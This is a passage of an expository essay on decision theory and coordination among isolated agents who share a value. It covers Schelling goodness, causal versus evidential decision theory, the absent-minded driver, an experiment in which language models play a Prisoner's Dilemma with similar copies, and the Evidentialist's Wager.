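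Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima Are Global Nash Equilibria* that if no small change to the rule that everyone in such a team follows would improve the outcome, then no single agent can improve it by changing alone. To see why, suppose one agent could gain *g* by switching to some other behaviour. If each of the *n* agents switched to it with a tiny probability *ε*, the outcome would improve by about *nεg*, because the chance that two or more switch together is of order *ε*², which is far smaller. This would be a small change to the common rule that improves the outcome, which contradicts the assumption that there is none.

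This means random choice is an equilibrium, even though it leaves a quarter of the work undone when there are two agents. They could do better if one leaned slightly towards the first task and the other towards the second. Emmons and colleagues identify broad classes of games in which such opposite changes would help. But if nothing distinguishes the two agents, neither has a reason to lean the opposite way from the other.

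People can use even a trivial difference between them to take opposite roles. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, paired people for 30 rounds of a game in which they did best together if exactly one of them pressed a button. The one who pressed got more, so their interests weren't identical. The experimenters made one player red and the other blue, and showed both the same roll of a coloured die before each round. If each player pressed only when the die matched their own colour, exactly one of them would press.

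Pressing only when the die matched the other player's colour would have worked just as well if both players had done it, though that rule is less obvious. The players saw each other's choices after every round, so they could try to work out which rule their partner was using. A model based on this kind of inference correctly predicted 67.0% of choices in the first experiment, against 61.5% for a model of simple trial-and-error learning. It isn't clear how well the players would have done with only one round and no feedback.

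The colours helped because the experimenters made sure that the two players had different ones. If each player had drawn a colour independently, half the pairs would have shared a colour. Isolated civilisations could label themselves by some feature, such as whether their galaxy has an odd or even number of stars, but a feature that varies independently from one civilisation to another is no better than a private coin toss. Two civilisations that used it to choose between two tasks would do only 75% of the work on average. Differences in ability are more useful, since a civilisation that is unusually good at mathematics has a reason to choose it. But two civilisations might both be good at mathematics, and neither could find out that the other was.

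### Agreeing on what is good

Strangers can use their shared value in these ways only if they know what it is. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) asks whether very different civilisations could at least converge on the same moral verdicts. For a multiple-choice question and a population, the essay defines the Schelling answer as the one that members would most often give under two conditions:

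1. Someone asks each member separately, with little or no communication between them.
2. It is common knowledge that everyone is trying to give the most common answer.

An act is "cosmically Schelling-good" if "good" is the Schelling answer among all plausible intelligent civilisations. Such an act might still not be good, because the term describes only what those civilisations would answer. A verdict such as "stealing is bad" also means only that the theft involved in an act counts against it.

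Stealing is the essay's main example. Any civilisation needs fairly stable expectations about who controls which resources, and theft upsets them. The argument that stealing is bad is therefore short and general, while an argument that it is good would depend on special circumstances. Intelligent beings can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so even a civilisation that steals from outsiders could recognise that others would converge on "bad".

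The essay claims that convergence is easier with more participants. If you had to meet someone in Paris while the phone network and internet were down, you would probably go to the Eiffel Tower. If ten random strangers were in the same position, each trying to join the largest group, you could be more confident about where to go, because the most popular place among many people is easier to predict than one person's choice. If walking there takes effort, this greater confidence also makes people more willing to try, which gives others more reason to go. The essay calls this the Schelling participation effect.

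Suppose there are only two possible meeting places and each stranger has a 60% chance of choosing the Tower. One stranger will choose it 60% of the time, but a majority of 11 strangers will choose it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A large crowd helps you only if you are right about which place people favour. If each stranger has only a 40% chance of choosing the Tower and you go there, you will almost certainly miss the majority of a large crowd. The essay accepts that the process needs a strong enough starting point.

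Large numbers help civilisations that want to be with the majority, but make success less likely when everyone has to match. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of choosing the focal option, two agents both choose it 81% of the time, 12 agents all choose it 28% of the time, and 100 agents almost never do.

Real civilisations may not be trying to converge. The essay stipulates common knowledge of the question and of everyone's intention to match, but strangers who have never communicated have no obvious way to acquire it. One commenter doubts that they would even choose the same questions. He imagines a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence and routinely take resources from each other without permission, so stealing might never become a moral issue. The author replies that the shared intention to converge is part of the thought experiment, not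 an assumption about real agents. This defends the definition, but real strangers would still have to guess which question to answer.

An answer that is easy to agree on may be wrong. In one of the essay's examples, 10% of the population thinks something is good for a simple reason, 20% thinks it is bad for a simple reason, and 70% thinks it is good for a reason that is hard to understand. A civilisation that understands only the simple reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", and may guess that "bad" is the Schelling answer. Those who understand the harder reason might guess the same if they doubt that others can follow it. The population could then converge on "bad" even though 80% of its members think the thing is good.

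Whether to go along with such a verdict depends on how much matching is worth. Suppose a civilisation knows that the easy verdict is wrong, but believes the other civilisation has a 90% chance of acting on it. Acting correctly adds 1 unit of value in its own region, and matching the other adds *m* units. The expected gain is 1 + 0.1*m* if it acts correctly and 0.9*m* if it follows the easy verdict, so it should follow the verdict only if *m* is greater than 1.25. If value is a sum over regions, *m* is zero, and each civilisation should act on its own best judgement.

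## Does my choice give me a reason to expect the same choice elsewhere?

Whiff and Poof will get the full 10 in the High-Low game if each expects the other to push, but neither has much reason to expect that. Suppose that Poof is an exact copy of Whiff in another galaxy, with the same information and the same way of reasoning. Poof will almost certainly make the same choice as Whiff. Such agents are correlated, meaning that each one's choice is evidence about the other's but doesn't cause it. Philosophers disagree about whether Whiff should take this evidence into account, and most of their debate concerns agents with different aims.

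### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own payoff. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives you more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if you both defect, you each get 1, when you could each have had 3 by cooperating. Should you still defect if the other player is your exact copy?

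According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for your payoff when you do *a* and the other player does *s*. CDT recommends the act with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

The probability *P*(*s*) is the same for both of your acts, because neither act affects what your copy does. If your copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*q* and defecting has one of 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is better whatever *q* is.

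Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of *s* given that you do *a*:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

An exact copy does whatever you do, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. If an imperfect copy matches you with probability *r*, whichever act you choose, cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better when *r* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

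David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. In the version described in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), you can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so can expect a million dollars. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

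The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that players needn't be copies of each other to expect the same choice. He called players "superrational" if they assume that anyone equally rational, facing the same problem, will reach the same conclusion. They therefore choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed another theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2018). It treats a decision as the output of a calculation that may run in several places at once, and recommends the output that would have the best results if every instance of the calculation produced it. You and your copy carry out the same calculation, so under this theory you should cooperate. Functional decision theory often agrees with EDT, but it ignores correlations that don't come from a shared calculation.

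### The same choices with a shared value

Now suppose that both players want the sum of the two payoffs to be as large as possible.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| You defect | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. EDT also recommends it, because cooperating is worth at least 5 and defecting at most 5, however the players' choices are correlated. Correlation mattered in the original game only because each player could gain by making the other worse off.

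Sharing a value doesn't always make the choice this easy. If mutual defection had given each player 2.8 instead of 1, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma for selfish players, but the sums would be 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 5.6 if neither does. Subtracting 5 from each sum and multiplying by 10 gives Whiff and Poof's table of 10, 0 and 6. Players who share the value are no longer tempted to exploit each other, but they can still get stuck in the worse of two equilibria.

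### Correlation in the High-Low game

Under causal decision theory (CDT), Whiff should push if it thinks the probability that Poof will push is greater than 0.375. If Poof is an exact copy of Whiff, this is also the probability that Whiff will push. If Whiff suspects that it won't push, it should expect the same of Poof, so CDT recommends not pushing, and the suspicion proves correct. If Whiff had started out expecting to push, that expectation would have proved correct too. CDT therefore allows either outcome, depending on what Whiff is inclined to do before it starts reasoning.

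EDT recommends pushing whenever

10 · *P*(Poof pushes | Whiff pushes) > 6 · *P*(Poof doesn't push | Whiff doesn't push).

With an exact copy, both probabilities are 1, so Whiff compares the 10 directly with the 6 and should push. Whiff makes the same comparison as a team reasoner, but without asking what "we" should do.

The correlation does not have to be strong either. If Poof is equally likely to match Whiff whichever act Whiff chooses, pushing is better unless a match is impossible. If the choices are independent, the condition for pushing to be better is the same as the causal one.

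EDT can still recommend not pushing if Whiff's not pushing is a much more reliable sign that Poof will do the same than Whiff's pushing is. Suppose Whiff thinks there is a 50% chance that Poof will push if Whiff does, but a 90% chance that Poof won't push if Whiff doesn't. Pushing then has an expected value of 5, and not pushing has an expected value of 5.4.

We can calculate how much similarity would overcome such pessimism. Cooper and colleagues treat a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that simulates the agent half the time and guesses at random the other half. In the same way, suppose Poof reasons exactly as Whiff does with probability *b*, and otherwise pushes with probability *p*₀ whatever Whiff does. EDT then recommends pushing if

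4*b* + (1 − *b*)(16*p*₀ − 6) > 0.

If *p*₀ is 0.3, Whiff should push as long as *b* is greater than about 23%. If *p*₀ is 0, so that only similar reasoning would lead Poof to push, *b* has to be greater than 60%.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines a kind of equilibrium based on the same idea. An agent who is thinking of abandoning a common plan assumes that each other agent will make the same change with probability *b* and will otherwise keep to the plan. At *b* = 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium. For Whiff and Poof, the plan in which neither pushes is stable only if *b* is at most 0.6. The plan in which each pushes with probability 0.375 is an equilibrium only at *b* = 0, because any chance of changing together makes a change worthwhile.

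Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies (*b* = 1) must follow the best plan that gives everyone the same behaviour. In the High-Low game, both copies push. This result is less useful when agents need to do different things, since two copies dividing two tasks still can't do better than tossing coins.

Distant strangers also have to estimate *b*, and the only mind each can examine is its own. Suppose Whiff knows nothing about how often agents like Poof push, and considers every frequency equally likely. Its own choice is a sample of one. By a standard rule of probability, pushing would raise the chance that Poof pushes from 1/2 to 2/3, and not pushing would raise the chance that Poof doesn't push by the same amount. Under EDT, pushing is worth about 6.7 and not pushing is worth 4. A causal decision theorist who put the chance at 1/2 would push as well. The two theories disagree only if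 Whiff has a reason to expect that Poof won't push and its own choice is strong enough evidence to outweigh that reason.

### The absent-minded driver

Agents can also be correlated because they are the same person at different times. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second junction (payoff 4). If he leaves at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area (0), and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (1). The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

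The driver at the first junction and the driver at the second are like two agents who share an aim but can't communicate. Piccione and Rubinstein credit a similar interpretation to the mathematician J. R. Isbell, who in 1957 described an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times. Neither driver knows which of the two they are, but they aren't causally isolated, since the first determines whether the second gets to choose.

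If the driver plans to exit at every junction, he gets 0, and if he plans never to exit, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *p* is 2/3. The economist Itzhak Gilboa treated the problem as a game between two agents who are equally likely to be the one at the first junction. These agents can do better than the driver, averaging 2, if one always exits and the other always continues. The driver can't do this because he has no way to give his two selves different roles.

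### What should he do at the junction?

Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 and then arrives at a junction. Over many such trips, he would reach the first junction every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so three-fifths of his junction visits would be to the first. He might therefore put the chance that he is there now at 3/5.

Now suppose he reconsiders, and assumes that a new choice of *p* will apply both here and at any later junction. His expected value is

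(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*).

The original plan gives 1.6, but continuing with probability 1/3 gives 1.8. The driver seems to have a reason to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing and still wants the same thing. Yet if he used the new probability on every trip, he would average only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. They argued that the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, and should take his behaviour at the other as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 there, exiting now is worth

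(3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6.

Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first junction and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is

(3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied by asking why the driver should think that a change now is "no evidence about future behavior" when he will face identical circumstances later. This is the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory again. Aumann, Hart and Perry treat the choice at the other junction as a causal decision theorist would, while an evidential decision theorist expects to make the same choice at both.

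The evidential driver can also keep to the best plan, but only if he forms his beliefs differently. Two common ways of forming them take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell one waking from another. "Thirders" count wakings and put the probability of heads at 1/3. "Halfers" put it at 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once either way.

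The driver put the chance of being at the first junction at 3/5 by counting visits, as a thirder would. A halfer reasons that every trip reaches a junction, so arriving at one tells him nothing about how the trip will end. He still values his plan at 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3, so he continues with that probability. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) argues that halfers face no paradox.

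An evidential driver who is also a thirder values his options at

2(4*p* − 3*p*²) / (1 + *p*).

He would continue with a probability of about 0.53 and average 1.28, slightly less than 4/3. His mistake is to count the longer trips twice. He gives them extra weight because they pass two junctions, and also assumes that one decision settles what happens at both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer studied which decision theory goes with which beliefs. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out the result:

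1. If a plan is the best one to make in advance, an evidential halfer has no reason to depart from it.
2. If an evidential halfer has no reason to depart from a plan, neither does a causal thirder.

Neither statement is true in reverse, as the High-Low game shows. Suppose one forgetful agent plays both parts and pushes with probability *p* each time. The expected value is 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)². An evidential halfer will settle only on always pushing, which is worth 10. A causal thirder could also settle on never pushing (6) or on pushing with probability 0.375 (3.75). Both theories allow the best plan when combined with suitable beliefs, but here only EDT rules out the worse ones.

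A causal halfer can do badly even in a simple bet. In an example adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, a coin toss determines whether a traveller passes one junction (heads) or two identical ones (tails). At each junction, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The causal halfer thinks the odds are even and accepts every time, so he loses $2 on tails and 45 cents on average. A causal thirder refuses because he thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. An evidential halfer refuses because he realises that if he accepts here, he will accept twice on tails.

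*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a causal thirder does as well as possible in every game of this kind where the total payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from each waking. Value is again separable in these games, so the forgetful agent has nothing to coordinate between wakings. The payoff in the High-Low game isn't such a sum, which is why a causal thirder can get stuck in it.

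These results concern situations that the agent can't tell apart. Tewolde and colleagues show that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide if an agent never faces the same situation twice in one game. This covers Whiff and Poof if each knows which of the two it is and sees no connection between their choices. In that case, the outcome where neither pushes is stable under both theories.

But agents who can tell themselves apart may still reason alike, and this creates a problem for EDT. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs a set of bets that an evidential Beauty accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. The bets depend on her treating her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. She could avoid the loss by ignoring that evidence, but this would be unreasonable if a brain examination had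 shown that the room's colour doesn't affect how she decides.

### Is evidence a reason to act?

Causal decision theorists object that EDT confuses evidence with influence. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene. But refusing to smoke can't remove the gene, so it seems foolish to give up something you enjoy just to avoid that evidence.

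*Egan and Agents* offers a test for cases where evidence misleads in this way. The test holds fixed some feature that matters to the outcome and is correlated with your act but causally independent of it. In the smoking case, you would be better off smoking whether or not you have the gene. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you would be better off defecting whatever your copy does.

One reply is that agents who follow EDT do better, since those who cooperate with their copies get 3 and those who defect get 1. Causal decision theorists answer that each cooperator could have got more by defecting. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the principle behind this answer, which is that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. It also reports a reply by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. He argues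 that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, where CDT appears to violate it.

*Can you control the past?* uses the example of a deterministic twin who makes exactly the same movements as you. If you decide to write something on a whiteboard, the same words appear on the twin's whiteboard light years away. The essay calls this extremely weird, but concludes that in a sense you can choose what appears on both boards, and that causal decision theory is therefore wrong. A causal decision theorist can accept that the words will match and still deny that you have any influence over the distant board.

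Philosophers have not settled this question. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that neither CDT nor EDT is right about every case, because Newcomb's problem supports CDT and some of Ahmed's examples support EDT. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against examples by Ahmed and Adam Elga that involve deterministic laws.

The causal decision theorist's objection is weaker when the agents share a value. If we hold Poof's choice fixed in the High-Low game, Whiff should push if Poof pushes and not otherwise, so neither act is better in both cases. If two copies both push because each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, a causal decision theorist can object to their reasoning but not to either act, since neither could have done better given what the other did.

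Some causal decision theorists reach the evidential answer another way. Cooper and colleagues discuss the idea that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might work by simulating you. If you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation, taking one box has an even chance of causing the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. Otherwise you are the real agent, and taking one box costs you $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500. They extend this approach to many other cases, provided that the other agent's behaviour doesn't jump as yours changes, and prove that it always allows the policy you would have chosen in advance. But as with the forgetful agent, allowing the best policy doesn't rule out worse ones.

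### What if you know your own motives?

Another objection is that introspection removes the correlation. The gene in the smoking case presumably works by giving people a craving. If you can already feel the craving, you have evidence that you carry the gene, and smoking adds no more. EDT then agrees with CDT that you may as well smoke. Defenders of EDT originally used this argument, known as the "tickle defence", to answer the smoking case.

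Causal decision theorists can object to the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy. If you and the other player are alike because you share a temperament, and you know your own temperament, then you already know what it implies about the other player, and you learn nothing more about them from your choice.

This objection works against some correlations but not all. If two agents share only a bold temperament, and Whiff already knows that it is bold, then whether Whiff pushes may be little evidence of what Poof will do. But an exact copy shares Whiff's whole reasoning process, and Whiff can't know where that process leads until it has finished. Similarly, someone who starts a long multiplication knows both numbers but not the answer. When she gets the answer, she also learns what anyone else who does the same calculation correctly will get. If Whiff knew its motives well enough to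 predict its decision, it would have nothing left to decide.

The evidential argument is therefore strongest for agents who share a method of reasoning, such as colonies that run the same decision procedure. Functional decision theory makes shared reasoning a requirement. It permits smoking because a gene doesn't carry out any part of your calculation. But two strangers may reach similar decisions by different methods, and there is no generally accepted criterion for when they are carrying out the same calculation.

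### How people and language models choose

Some people seem to treat their own choice as evidence of what others will choose. In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), students played a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas against different opponents, and were sometimes told in advance what the opponent had chosen. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

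Someone who would defect whether her opponent cooperated or defected has no causal reason to cooperate when she doesn't know which the opponent did. She could have an evidential reason, because her choice can be evidence of the opponent's only while she doesn't know it. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their choices could influence the opponent's, even though they don't believe it. But the students may not have thought through the two possibilities, and they defected in most games even when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

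Hofstadter tested superrationality more directly in 1983 by writing to 20 friends and acquaintances. Each made one choice, which counted in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other 19, with the payoffs in the table above. If everyone had cooperated, each would have scored 57. Instead, 14 defected and scored 43 each, while the 6 who cooperated scored 15 each. These were thoughtful people facing the same problem, yet they reached different conclusions. A stranger who estimates *b* from shared rationality alone could easily set it too high.

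Kundu and colleagues tested nine large language models, which can be much more alike than people are. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had it play a Prisoner's Dilemma ten times at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change happening by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of games, and never cooperated at higher levels.

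The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly because they thought it would raise their own payoffs, and rarely out of concern for the total. But they were poor at judging whether the similarity score was informative. Most responded similarly whether the score came from tests of moral reasoning or of general knowledge. When Kundu and colleagues told them it came from coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B seemed to recognise that it was noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

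## How much does correlation matter when the agents are very many?

A large universe may contain a great many near-copies of an agent. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the agent's choice as evidence about what all of them do, so every choice seems far more important under EDT. If you save a life and a billion exact copies of you face the same choice, EDT counts a billion and one lives saved, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only one, because you have no influence on the copies.

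The other agents needn't be exact copies. Suppose each of *M* others reasons exactly as you do with probability *b*, and otherwise chooses independently of you. Write *v*(*a*) for the value of act *a* in the region of whoever does it, and *c* for the average value of what an independent agent achieves. If value is separable and everyone has the same options, EDT values your doing *a* at

(1 + *Mb*) *v*(*a*) + *M*(1 − *b*) *c*.

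The second term is the same whatever you do, and the first multiplies every option's value by the same positive number. So the act that is best in your own region is still best, however many agents resemble you.

For example, suppose a donor can save three lives through one charity or two through another. If a million others face the same choice and *b* is 1%, the difference between the charities grows from one life to 10,001, but the donor should choose the first charity either way. The same factor multiplies any loss of impartial value, since every agent who follows the donor's reasoning also causes that loss.

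### When numbers change the ranking

If value isn't separable, correlation can reverse an agent's choice. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, an average utilitarian civilisation can either raise its ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 or add 100 billion people with welfare 1.5. Acting alone, it should add the new people if there is a large enough background population with an average welfare of 0.

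A background of ten trillion people is easily large enough for one civilisation. But if 10,000 exact copies of the civilisation are making the same choice, there are only a billion background people for each copy, so the copies together are not small compared with the background. Raising everyone's welfare then gives an overall average of 1.82, against 1.44 for adding people.

Thresholds have a similar effect, but here an agent needs to know how the correlation is distributed, not just its average. Hayward's graduates could each donate, adding 1 unit of value, or campaign for a reform worth 200 that needs all 100 of them. Suppose that graduates who don't reason as Henry does will donate. If there is a chance *b* that all 99 others reason as he does, and otherwise none do, campaigning is worth 99 + 101*b* and donating is worth 100, so he should campaign if *b* is above 1%. If each of the others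 independently has a chance *b* of reasoning as he does, he should campaign only if *b* is above 99.3%.

An agent's attitude to risk matters too. Suppose a safe policy yields 1 unit and a risky one yields either 2.1 units or nothing, with equal probability. A cautious agent alone in the universe might refuse the risk. If a million copies face the same choice and their outcomes are independent, the risky policy will almost certainly produce a total close to 1.05 million units, more than the 1 million the safe policy would guarantee. If the outcome depends on one unknown law of physics, all the copies win or lose together, and a cautious agent still has reason to refuse.

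Even with a separable value, EDT and CDT can rank options differently if the correlated agents face different situations. Suppose civilisations choose between strict and lax testing of new technologies. With lax testing, one civilisation would gain 1 unit because its instruments are good, but ten others would each lose half a unit because theirs are poor. If *b* is 30% for each of the ten, the effect of lax testing under EDT is 1 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so EDT recommends strict testing to the civilisation with good instruments, while CDT recommends lax testing. The conflict would disappear if all eleven followed the rule "test as strictly as your instruments require", because each would then do what was best for its own civilisation.

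### The Evidentialist's Wager

In the simple separable case, multiplying the stakes by a common factor doesn't change how CDT or EDT ranks the options, but it might matter to someone unsure which theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that such a person, if altruistic, should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

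Their main example is Newcomb's problem with a cure for a fatal disease in place of money. The first box certainly holds one dose, and the second holds ten if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. The argument has three premises:

1. Informed experts disagree about decision theory, so you should give EDT at least some credence.
2. The universe probably contains many agents who face similar problems and reason as you do. They raise the stakes according to EDT and leave them unchanged according to CDT.
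3. When you are uncertain between theories, you should hedge, by giving more weight to a theory on which more is at stake.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. According to EDT, taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking one. One way to hedge is to multiply each theory's stakes by your credence in it and follow the theory with the larger product. If every other agent has a *b* of 1%, the credence in EDT needed to justify taking one box falls quickly as the number of agents grows.

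| Other agents | Lives at stake according to EDT | Credence in EDT needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 10.2% |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 million | 88,009 | 0.0011% |

The wager could also help Whiff and Poof. Suppose they are exact copies, but each starts by thinking the other has only a 30% chance of pushing. CDT then favours not pushing by 1.2 units, and EDT favours pushing by 4. If there are a million other pairs just like them, EDT favours pushing by about 4 million, and a credence in EDT of one in 3 million is enough to make both push. Once each expects the other to follow this argument, CDT recommends pushing as well.

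### Should anyone hedge?

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging between CDT and EDT with pairs of cases. In one case, taking a second box gains you a stick of gum according to CDT but loses a million lives according to EDT. Most people would leave the gum. In another, taking both boxes gains a million lives according to CDT, while taking only one gains a stick of gum according to EDT. Here taking both seems right. Someone who followed whichever theory is correct would take the same number of boxes in both cases.

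They also imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Not buying it seems reckless when lives depend on the choice. But under either theory alone, you should keep the $5 and act on that theory at once. Paying makes sense only if your uncertainty about the theories can affect what you should do.

If you should be uncertain about decision theories, you should presumably also be uncertain about how to hedge between them, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Some philosophers reject hedging and say that you should follow the theory you find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and defend only the conditional claim that if you should hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

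Hedging also requires EDT and CDT to measure value on a common scale, so that a life saved counts for as much in one calculation as in the other. It isn't obvious that two theories of rational choice share such a scale. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the theories assign outcomes different probabilities but the same values, so an agent should use a single measure of value for both.

MacAskill and colleagues use the example of an evil twin to show that this choice of scale doesn't in itself favour EDT. You face Newcomb's problem with $10,000 for charity in the first box and possibly $20,000 in the second. Your twin makes the same choice as you with half the money, and gives it to a cause that undoes as much good per dollar as your charity does. CDT still puts the stakes at $10,000, but for EDT they fall from $9,600 to $4,800. However, MacAskill and colleagues also argue that in a universe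 with many correlated agents, EDT's stakes would almost always be larger. CDT's recommendation would then rarely prevail.

The wager can also make tiny probabilities decisive. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ lives in the future. If all those people faced the same problem and *b* were 1%, a credence in EDT of about one in a quadrillion would be enough to decide the choice in EDT's favour. Many people would distrust any argument that gives so much weight to a theory they consider almost certainly false. Defenders of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) accept that this objection is fair when the wager is put to someone nearly certain of CDT, but they don't think anyone should be that certain.

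They also point out that a small influence on each agent needn't mean a small chance of influencing anyone. If each of a million agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reasoning as you do, about a thousand will, and the chance that fewer than 900 will is below 0.1%. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them do, you will probably influence nobody. The expected number is a thousand in both cases, but in the second it comes entirely from an unlikely outcome.

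### Correlations that point the other way

Some agents might tend to take both boxes when you take one. If they outnumbered the agents who tend to choose as you do, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. If the two groups exactly balanced, the extra stakes would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. They also think the agents who tend to choose as you do are probably the majority, because you have no particular reason to consider yourself unusual.

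Knowing that an exact balance is unlikely doesn't help someone who has no idea which group is larger. Suppose you think it equally likely that the other agents add 10,000 times your own stakes and that they subtract as much. The two possibilities cancel in the expected value, even though one of them is true. But thinking one slightly more likely is enough to restore the wager. With odds of 50.1 to 49.9 in favour of agents who choose alike, the expected factor is 1 + 0.002 × 10,000, or 21, which is more than the 11.25 that someone with a 1% credence in EDT needs.

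There is some reason to expect more agents who reason as you do than agents who reliably do the opposite. You know of at least one of the first kind, yourself, and you may know of none of the second. Methods of reasoning that work well are also likely to survive in many places, while it is hard to see what would produce large numbers of agents who systematically reach the opposite conclusions to yours.

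### Where do the figures come from?

Nobody has measured *b* for distant agents. MacAskill and colleagues call the number of correlated agents and the strength of the correlation "a thorny empirical matter", and offer 1% as an illustration. Some of the uncertainty is empirical, such as how often intelligent life arises, but there may be no fact that settles the rest.

EDT uses an agent's own estimates of what others will do if it pushes and what they will do if it doesn't, rather than using observed frequencies directly. The agent will either push or not, so one of these estimates can never be tested. Two agents could predict everything they observe equally well and still have very different estimates of what others would have done if they had chosen differently. Isolated agents can't test either estimate, because they never find out what the others did.

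Frequencies can still guide these estimates. Experimenters can run many copies of a language model and count how often they agree. A civilisation that wants to use such a count has to decide which agents it resembles. Its estimate may depend on whether it chooses all intelligent species, all species that have studied decision theory, or all that have read about this problem.

Such disagreements can stop even agents who share a value from coordinating. If Whiff thinks that an agent who reasons differently would push with probability 30%, then under EDT it should push when *b* is above about 23%. Suppose Whiff puts *b* at 30% and Poof, with the same evidence, puts it at 10%. Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 0. In the simple separable case the disagreement would have done no harm, because the factor 1 + *Mb* doesn't change the ranking, whatever *b* is.

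Defenders of ECL answer that good reasoners should come to resemble each other. If there is one correct way to reason, they will tend to find it, and if there isn't, success will favour some ways over others. This argument supports a *b* above zero, but it doesn't show whether *b* is 50% or 0.001%, and agents who agree about physics may disagree about decision theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, did some of the work on ECL, but according to CLR's *Overview*, ECL isn't currently one of its research priorities.

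### Does learning about others weaken the correlation?

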